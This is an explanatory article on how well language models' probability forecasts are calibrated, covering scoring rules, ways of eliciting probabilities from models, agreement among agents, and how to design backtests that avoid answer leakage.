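# Probability forecasts from language models: how well calibrated they are, and what disagreement among agents shows

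## What calibration means, and two kinds of uncertainty

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow or 0.65 for a bill passing by June. Meteorologists, economists and bettors have long made such forecasts, and statisticians have developed ways to grade them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make them too. Anyone can ask one a question about next month's inflation figure and get back "about 35%", and can easily put the same question to a hundred copies of the model. It is harder to know how far to trust the 35%, or what it means if the copies disagree. Discussing these questions requires a few terms, most of them from weather forecasting and statistics.

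### How a language model produces a number

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Researchers call these pieces tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps. The network first computes a raw score zᵥ for each token v, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

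P(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting the user or operator can choose. The program writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. Lowering T lengthens the long segments and shortens the short ones. Suppose at T = 1 the token "Yes" has probability 0.7 and "No" has 0.3. At T = 0.5 "Yes" rises to 0.84, at T = 2 it falls to 0.60, and as T approaches zero the program picks "Yes" every time.

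A forecast such as "70%" is itself text generated by this process, so a second run with the same model and question may end in "60%" because of sampling noise. The 70% that the model writes is its stated probability, which is a different quantity from the token probability that its output layer gives to a word such as "Yes". Neither is necessarily accurate. Training fits the model to text, so a high token probability, as Aboulalaâ stresses, means that a continuation is typical of such text, not that it is true.

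### Questions that resolve

Grading a forecast requires a question whose answer nobody can later dispute. Most of the research uses yes-or-no questions, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives their form as "Will event E occur by time s?" One question in the paper is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The agreement must be a written document signed by authorized representatives of both governments, and official sources or major news outlets must confirm it. An informal understanding or a pause declared by only one side does not count. Without such rules, a forecaster might be predicting a treaty while the judge counts a three-day truce.

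Some questions also specify the document that will settle them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question resolves from the statistics office's August 13 release. Once the answer is known, researchers record the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and compare it with the forecast p. The base rate is the share of questions in a set that resolve Yes. It was 28.5% for the 965 questions on which Turtel and colleagues tested their models.

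### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 80% of the events given a probability of about 0.80 happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. An event with a probability of 0.7, for example, fails to happen three times in ten. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes the usual check, the reliability diagram. The analyst sorts forecasts of similar value into bins and plots one point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts produce points close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal on the right, where the forecast probabilities are high, and above it on the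 left, where they are low.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total number of forecasts, p̄ₖ is the bin's average forecast, and ȳₖ is the share of its events that happened. Wang and colleagues, like many others, use ten bins of equal width. A lower value means better calibration, though the value can be very misleading in small samples.

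A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination, which is the ability to rank events that happened above events that did not. For example, on a set with a base rate of 28.5%, answering 0.285 to every question gives an ECE of zero but does not show which events are more likely. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked event that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving a set of calibrated forecasts ruins their calibration but does not change their AUC.

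### Scoring rules

The most widely used score responds to both qualities. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who remarked that the grading of weather forecasts had by then been controversial for more than half a century. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

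BS = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant forecast of 0.5 always earns 0.25.

If ten events each have a forecast of 0.8 and six of them happen, the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.2. Each of the six that happened has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the four that did not has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. These add up to 2.8, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.28. A forecast of 0.6 for all ten would have scored 0.24.

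The log score uses logarithms instead of squares. As a penalty, where lower is better, it is

LS = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

(Turtel and colleagues drop the leading minus sign, so higher is better.) The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of exactly zero would make the log penalty infinite, so researchers often limit forecasts to a range just short of 0 and 1. Turtel and colleagues limit theirs to between 0.001 and 0.999.

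Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

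q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, |p − y|, lacks this property. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming certainty. The percentage of correct calls has a milder fault, since it treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

An honest score is still a mixture, however. The table grades three forecasters on the same ten events, six of which happen.

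| Forecasts | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Log score (penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 for the six that happen, 0.45 for the other four | 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The forecaster with the best Brier score has by far the worst calibration. It ranks the events perfectly, but its probabilities are much too moderate. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the average score would fall if the forecaster replaced each forecast with the share of events given that forecast that happened. Discrimination is how much lower those corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast at the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast. The forecaster who always answers 0.8 scores 0.04 − 0 + 0.24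 = 0.28, and the one with perfect ranking scores 0.20 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.20.

The same thing happens with real models, though the effect is smaller. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model with different scoring rules as the reward. The copy with the best Brier score (0.1648) also had the best AUC, but a copy with a Brier score of 0.1653 had the lowest ECE (0.043, against 0.057). The Brier difference is too small to justify preferring either copy, but the ECE difference could matter to someone who acts on the probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that an overconfident forecaster can get a good score by ranking events well, but anyone who weighs a probability against the costs of acting relies on the number itself. A company that buys insurance whenever the forecast risk exceeds 0.7 will buy too often if events with a forecast of 0.8 happen 60% of the time.

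The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little on its own. For a base rate r, the term equals r(1 − r), which is 0.25 for an even split and much less for a lopsided one. In the test set used in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), 83% of the events resolved No. The stated probabilities of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 0.146 there. This is well below 0.25 but slightly worse than the score of about 0.141 from answering 17% to every question. The comparison is a little harsh, because a forecaster would have had to know that 17% in advance.

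### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models studies a different number, the confidence a model reports that its answer to a question in mathematics or general knowledge is correct. Dai and colleagues explain why results about this kind of confidence do not simply carry over to forecasting. A mathematical problem contains no randomness, so a perfect system would always answer correctly with confidence 1.0, and any doubt reflects knowledge or ability the system lacks. Future events can remain partly random however much one knows. Even a perfect system would give a probability of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads on the next toss.

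The best attainable Brier score is 0 on arithmetic and 0.25 on coin tosses. Forecasts near 50% may therefore reflect either a weak forecaster or a hard question. A model that has learned to be confident about arithmetic may still be overconfident or underconfident about elections.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous in practice. If a model answers "No, 90% confident" when asked whether an event will happen, the answer could mean that the event has a 10% chance, or that the model rates its own analysis as 90% reliable, which leaves the event's probability open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use an example borrowed from weather forecasting to distinguish an event's probability from confidence in the estimate. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or have a best estimate of 20% but be very unsure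 of it because she has little data.

### Chance and ignorance

The two forecasters illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from chance in the event, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might reasonably give each answer 50%, as they would for the coin. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word (it means head) but not about the coin toss.

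Most events involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. A thousand tosses would reveal the bias almost exactly, but the next toss would be just as random as before. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what evidence can be obtained. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of data that overlap on one measurement, so that no rule can separate them. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, and the uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) document in *Position* that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in contradictory ways, but the simple definition is enough to explain why several forecasts might be more informative than one.

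An agent is one run of a model that produces its own forecast, possibly with its own prompt or search results. Ten agents asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads might all answer 50%. Asked for the probability that the incumbent wins an obscure local election, they might answer 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the forecasts, is zero for the coin and about 24 percentage points for the election. A natural interpretation is that the coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric, while the election's is largely epistemic. If so, the spread is useful to anyone who can delay a decision, because a day spent looking for local polls might change the election forecast a good deal, while no amount of research could change the coin forecast.

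That reading may be wrong. The ten election forecasts could differ because of sampling noise alone, which has no connection to what a local poll would reveal. Agreement can also mislead, since ten copies of one model might all write 50% out of a shared habit of giving that answer when the prompt contains little information. The spread also doesn't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. Over many similar elections, the average forecast of 50% might match the frequency of the outcomes very well or be far off, however much the individual agents disagree. Whether the stated probabilities match how often the events happen is therefore a separate question from whether the spread among agents measures what they do not know.

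## Getting a probability out of the model

The most direct way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for a number. One can also ask for a word such as "unlikely" and convert it to a probability, read the probability that the output layer gives to "Yes", ask many times and count the answers, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same question and model. Some need only a chat window, while others require the model's weights.

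Most of the methods date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model's answer to a factual question was right. Tests on future events came later. The best method has turned out to depend on the task.

### Asking for a number

To get a stated probability, a program inserts the question into a prompt, the model writes its reasoning and a number, and the program extracts the number. Dai and colleagues prompted the model to act as an expert forecaster. They gave it the question, the resolution criteria, the current date and the closing date, and asked for a rationale followed by a number between 0 and 1. Because models sometimes decline to predict, they also told it to give a number in all circumstances and suggested the base rate as a last resort. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the sampling noise. Each forecast takes one run of the model,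 and most of the computation goes to generating the reasoning.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The target confidence was GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of problem. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested it on other kinds. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability had the lower error, 0.104 against 0.155.

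Despite such mixed results, Lin and colleagues preferred stated numbers because a stated number refers to the claim itself, while a token probability refers to a particular wording. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even when the model has little doubt about the claim.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for an answer and a probability, without special training. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 when the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. On science exam questions the two methods were close (0.201 and 0.219), but the ECE fell to 0.056 when the researchers asked for four candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the most likely. They took the idea from psychology, where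 considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. A forecasting prompt could do something similar by asking for ways an event might fail to happen, though the experiment covered only factual questions.

Later work was less encouraging. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models' stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because they imitate the way people talk about certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) points to another cause. The researchers showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were in the answer. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and as part of the user's message in the other. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher in the first version.

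This matters for anyone who gets a forecast and then asks "how sure are you?" in the same conversation. Asking for the event's probability directly avoids the problem. Pasting the earlier analysis into a new message may reduce it, though nobody seems to have tried this on future events.

### Probability words

Models often express uncertainty in words unless asked for a number. To use "unlikely" in a calculation, you need to know what number it stands for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the matching number between 0 and 100. They ran each prompt ten times on each model and compared the averages with a summary of 20 studies of human readers.

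The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and agreed with them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words the models gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%. The upward shift seemed larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and statistically borderline.

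Readers will therefore tend to take a model's probability word to mean a lower probability than the model would assign to it. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely", the patient may be more reassured than the model's numerical estimate would justify.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the translation works in both directions. They gave a model a number, asked for the word that best describes it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word represents. On average, the second number differed from the original by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models. It also introduced some odd failures.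 In several trials, one model estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

These experiments used words in isolation, with one wording of the instructions. Context can also change the number a model gives. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they judged true.

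Given enough past answers, one can convert a word such as "likely" into a probability by measuring how often the answers it accompanied were correct. When Tian and colleagues converted GPT-4's expressions using a survey of 123 people, the ECE on science questions was 0.148. It fell to 0.028 when they replaced the survey values with the model's actual success rate for each expression, measured on separate questions. This method is useful for existing text, such as an archive of written reports. For new forecasts, asking the model for a number takes no more effort than asking for a word and provides more information.

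### Token probabilities

With access to the output layer, there is no need for the model to write a number. The analyst asks a yes-or-no question, stops at the point where the answer is due, and reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Other tokens, such as "Probably", take up some of the total, so the forecast is the share that belongs to "Yes":

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has 0.56 and "No" has 0.24, the forecast is 0.70. Substituting the formula that turns raw scores into token probabilities, the sum over the vocabulary cancels and leaves

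P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(Yes) − z(No)) / T))

so the forecast depends only on the gap between two raw scores and on the temperature. At T = 1, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. If the model answers at once, the cost is a single pass through the network, far less than a page of reasoning.

The name P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They had a model propose an answer to a question, showed it the question and the answer again, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence. This probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it contained twenty. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question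 also helped it judge short answers.

Those models had no chat training. A version trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. In the formula above, that change turns a forecast of 0.95 into 0.77.

The closest comparison for forecasters comes from Dai and colleagues, who needed baselines for a calibrator, a separate model that corrects finished forecasts. They used 1,614 yes-or-no test questions, 420 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1,194 from the prediction market Polymarket. All resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The prompt contained no news articles, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. P(True) requires open weights, and the researchers computed it for six open models.

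| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, P(True) | AUC, stated | AUC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.655 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.661 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.655 | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.621 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.216 | 0.639 | 0.623 |

The token probabilities were worse calibrated in every model, and in Llama-3.3-70B the error more than doubled. The ranking of events worsened much less, and in five of the six models the two methods' AUCs differed by no more than about 0.02.

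Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If the reasoning concludes that the deal will probably fall through, "No" is almost the only word that can follow, so its probability approaches 1. The token probability then reflects how clearly the text leads to that word, and no longer reflects the doubt expressed in the reasoning.

The scores fit this explanation. If every forecast were exactly 0 or 1, the Brier score and the ECE would both equal the share of wrong calls. For Llama-3.3-70B, P(True) had a Brier score of 0.265, an ECE of 0.265 and 27.4% wrong calls, so nearly all its forecasts must have been close to 0 or 1. Showing that the reasoning pushed them there would require a run without reasoning.

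Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite order on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for all six models they tested. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. On the exam questions, its chat version had an ECE of 0.513 for stated percentages and 0.233 for P(True). On future events, the ECEs were 0.140 and 0.216, respectively.

The model is the same, so the difference must come from the task and the prompts. The exam test showed the model each of the four options in turn, three of them wrong, and asked how confident it was in that option. A model that writes "95%" after almost any proposed answer scores very badly on such a test. Asking for the probability of an event doesn't propose an answer in this way. The results of Dai and colleagues are more relevant to forecasting, but they cover one prompt and open models that were no longer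 new when the paper appeared.

### Counting sampled answers

An analyst without access to token probabilities can estimate them by asking the same yes-or-no question n times at a temperature above zero and taking the share of runs that answer "Yes". Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities from ten samples, because many providers of closed models did not return token probabilities.

The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of runs. For a true share of 0.7, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten runs and nearly 5 points with a hundred. The compute needed rises in proportion to n.

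If the model answers immediately, the share should approach the token probability as n grows, and it does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a correlation of 0.982 between the two. If the model reasons first, the share estimates something slightly different:

P(Yes) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(Yes | r)

Here r ranges over all the reasoning texts the model might write. The probability of "Yes" after any one text may be near 0 or 1, but it differs between texts, and the share of "Yes" answers averages over them. Counting answers across runs can therefore give a moderate forecast even when the token probability from a single run is extreme.

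A more basic weakness of counting yes-or-no votes across runs is that each vote omits the probability the model reached in that run. If the model's reasoning arrives at a 70% chance in every run, the model answers "Yes" every time, and the forecast is 100%.

The share also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting unrelated to the event. When Sarfati and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small open model trained for forecasting, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6, and the average stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout. Reading the share as a probability would therefore have given very different forecasts at different temperatures. Asking each run for a probability and averaging the answers avoids the voting problem, because a run that arrives at 70%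 then contributes 70%.

### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Building one takes several steps:

1. Run the model on many questions whose answers are known, and record whether each of its answers was right.
2. Save the activations from one layer while leaving the model itself unchanged.
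3. Combine the activations of all the tokens into one summary φ(X), for example by averaging them.
4. Fit weights W and a constant b so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(W·φ(X) + b))) predicts whether the answer was right, using the log score as the penalty.

A forecast then needs only the activations and a little arithmetic. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built an early version of this by adding an output that predicted whether the model could answer a question, but they retrained the whole model along with it. Its predictions were very well calibrated on trivia similar to its training questions, but often poorly on other tasks.

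Sarfati and colleagues applied probes to forecasting. Most of their prompts include news articles, and the questions ask for a short answer, such as the court where a hearing will take place. The probability is therefore the chance that the model's answer is right, not quite the probability of a yes-or-no event. On 302 test questions with ten runs each, a probe on layer 21 of Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The gap between the two was larger in two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255). When Eternis-Forecaster stated a confidence of about 0.93, its answers were right 70% of the time.

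This comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of known outcomes, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. In Eternis-Forecaster 8B the two ranked answers about equally well (AUC 0.756 and 0.758), so recalibrating the stated numbers might have closed much of the gap. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers recalibrated one model's stated confidence, and its ECE was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). The evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe also ranked answers clearly better (AUC 0.783 against 0.691).

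To see when a forecast takes shape, the same researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model of the same family, answered at once. On 67% of the test questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

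The reasoning mostly concentrated probability on the leading answer, which happened on about two thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. This is good indirect support for Dai and colleagues' explanation of extreme token probabilities, because the reasoning made the model more confident without making it much more accurate.

An immediate answer also took 50 to 70 times less compute. The model was right about 56% of the time when its immediate probabilities were concentrated on one answer, and 13% of the time when they were most scattered. Sarfati and colleagues used this spread to choose which questions the model should reason through in full, which cut the generated text by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, the articles were already in the prompt. A model that searches for news as it reasons can learn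 things that it couldn't have included in an immediate answer.

### Eliciting likelihoods instead of a forecast

All these methods require the model to weigh the evidence as a whole. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model judge one piece of evidence at a time and uses a formula to weigh the pieces together. The prior probability comes from historical data or, if none is available, from querying the model without any evidence. In each later query, the model sees the question and a single item, such as a news article, and judges how strongly that item supports or opposes each possible outcome.

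A fixed table converts the judgment into numbers. Strong support for an outcome means that such an item would appear with probability 0.85 if the outcome is true and 0.15 if it is false. The logarithm of the ratio is ℓ = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, and strong opposition gives −1.73. Leaving aside some weights, the update for an outcome that may be true or false is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + Σᵢ ℓᵢ

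With a prior of 20%, one strongly supporting article raises the forecast to 59%, and a second raises it to 89%. If both articles repeat the same press release, the second should not change the forecast, so the model labels the original source of each article and the program keeps one article per source. A user can delete an article and recompute the forecast to see how much that article mattered, which is difficult when the forecast comes from a page of reasoning.

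On 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the ECE was 0.184 with the ordinary method, in which the model reads all the evidence together, and 0.088 with LEAP, which used about twice as many tokens. When Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary method the same prior and averaged two runs to match LEAP's token use, its ECE was still 0.147. Removing the prior raised LEAP's ECE to 0.213, worse than the ordinary method's, and removing the check for shared sources raised it to 0.158.

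Sixty tasks are very few for measuring calibration. The full benchmark has 347 tasks, but only 157 came from a set of forecasting questions, and the rest had fixed answers that a model could look up. Across the full benchmark, LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and left it about the same for the other two. LEAP looks promising for forecasts that someone will need to audit, but there is still little evidence that it improves calibration on future events.

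### Choosing a method for open and closed models

A closed model runs on its provider's servers and usually returns only text, so the sensible default is to ask it for the probability of the event as a number, with the resolution criteria and dates in the prompt. LEAP also works with closed models and suits forecasts where the evidence has already been gathered and the reader wants to know what each item contributed. Counting yes-or-no answers takes more model calls than asking for a number and tends to give probabilities that are too extreme, so it is hard to recommend when the model can state a probability.

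Every method is available with an open model, but the evidence from Dai and colleagues suggests that the stated number is still the best starting point. Token probabilities are useful for sorting thousands of questions with little compute, provided the program reads them before any reasoning and someone checks against past outcomes whether they are too high or too low. A probe makes sense for an organization that will ask one model many similar questions and already has many resolved ones. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs for the GLM models on 3,945 questions with three runs each. If the organization changes models, it has to collect the activations and train the probe again.

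## Designing a fair test of calibration

A fair test of calibration compares a model's probabilities with outcomes the model could not have known. In a live test, the model answers questions about the future and researchers wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, researchers use questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the model to what people knew on some earlier date. Researchers usually run backtests because a live test can last months or years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways backtests go wrong, and later work has measured several of them.

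Both kinds of test follow the same steps:

1. Choose the questions by a rule fixed in advance, and write down how each will resolve.
2. Fix the information date, the last day whose news the forecaster may use.
3. Record every forecast with its date, the model version, the prompt and any pages the model read.
4. Wait for the outcomes or, in a backtest, make sure that neither the model nor its search tool can reach them.
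5. Score the forecasts, and score a constant forecast at the base rate for comparison.
6. Put error bars on the scores, allowing for questions that share a cause.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a live test of this kind. From January to April 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to 173 forecasting programs every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes, so all answered with about the same news available. It asked 327 questions and later annulled 30 of them.

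### Choosing the questions

In a backtest, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 might include this question because it has resolved. But a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions that they could have confirmed by the test date, whether the answer was Yes or No.

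Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different problem. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a question can reveal its own answer. One set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on the later ones, without any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. The same test on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus gave 55%, close to guessing.

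Errors in resolving questions can also distort a calibration test. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when a program resolves questions by searching the web. If 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly says 1% will look overconfident.

### Leakage through training data

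Leakage occurs when the forecaster receives information from after the information date. It can come from the model's training data. Companies publish a training cutoff for most models, but these dates are approximate, so asking only about later events may not prevent leakage. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. This may have been a guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the company doesn't add later news to the model's standing instructions.

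Newer models have later training cutoffs, which leaves fewer usable questions, so some researchers use older events and tell the model to ignore what it knows about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models and 477 questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and some after. The models scored much better on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the gap. About 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it is not a reliable way to detect leakage.

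To check whether the older questions were just easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had a score of 0.204. On questions that neither model's training data could have covered, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

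Leakage can also change which models look best. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The average forecast of ten commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.345 for five small open ones. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Some of the change in ranking must be due to chance, and Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking.

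Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is a common check for leakage, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that it can't distinguish leakage from a model's legitimately better knowledge of events close to its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions.

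Zhang and Stadie offer two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff. This points to leakage, because background knowledge goes out of date gradually but memorized outcomes stop at that date. The second is to take the tested model's change in score and subtract that of a similar model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. This overstates the leakage if the comparison model is much weaker.

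To validate these methods, they trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the test questions. One such document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The jump in score appeared at the right date. Among real models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant jump for several others, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

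A simpler test is to give the model just a date and ask about an outcome it could know only from text written after that date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses this test on models that read central bank statements, and also compares models from the same family with successive training cutoffs.

Even partial memory has a large effect. Suppose a leak moves a forecast p a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y), so the leak removes a share

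1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

of the Brier penalty. Moving halfway removes 75% of it.

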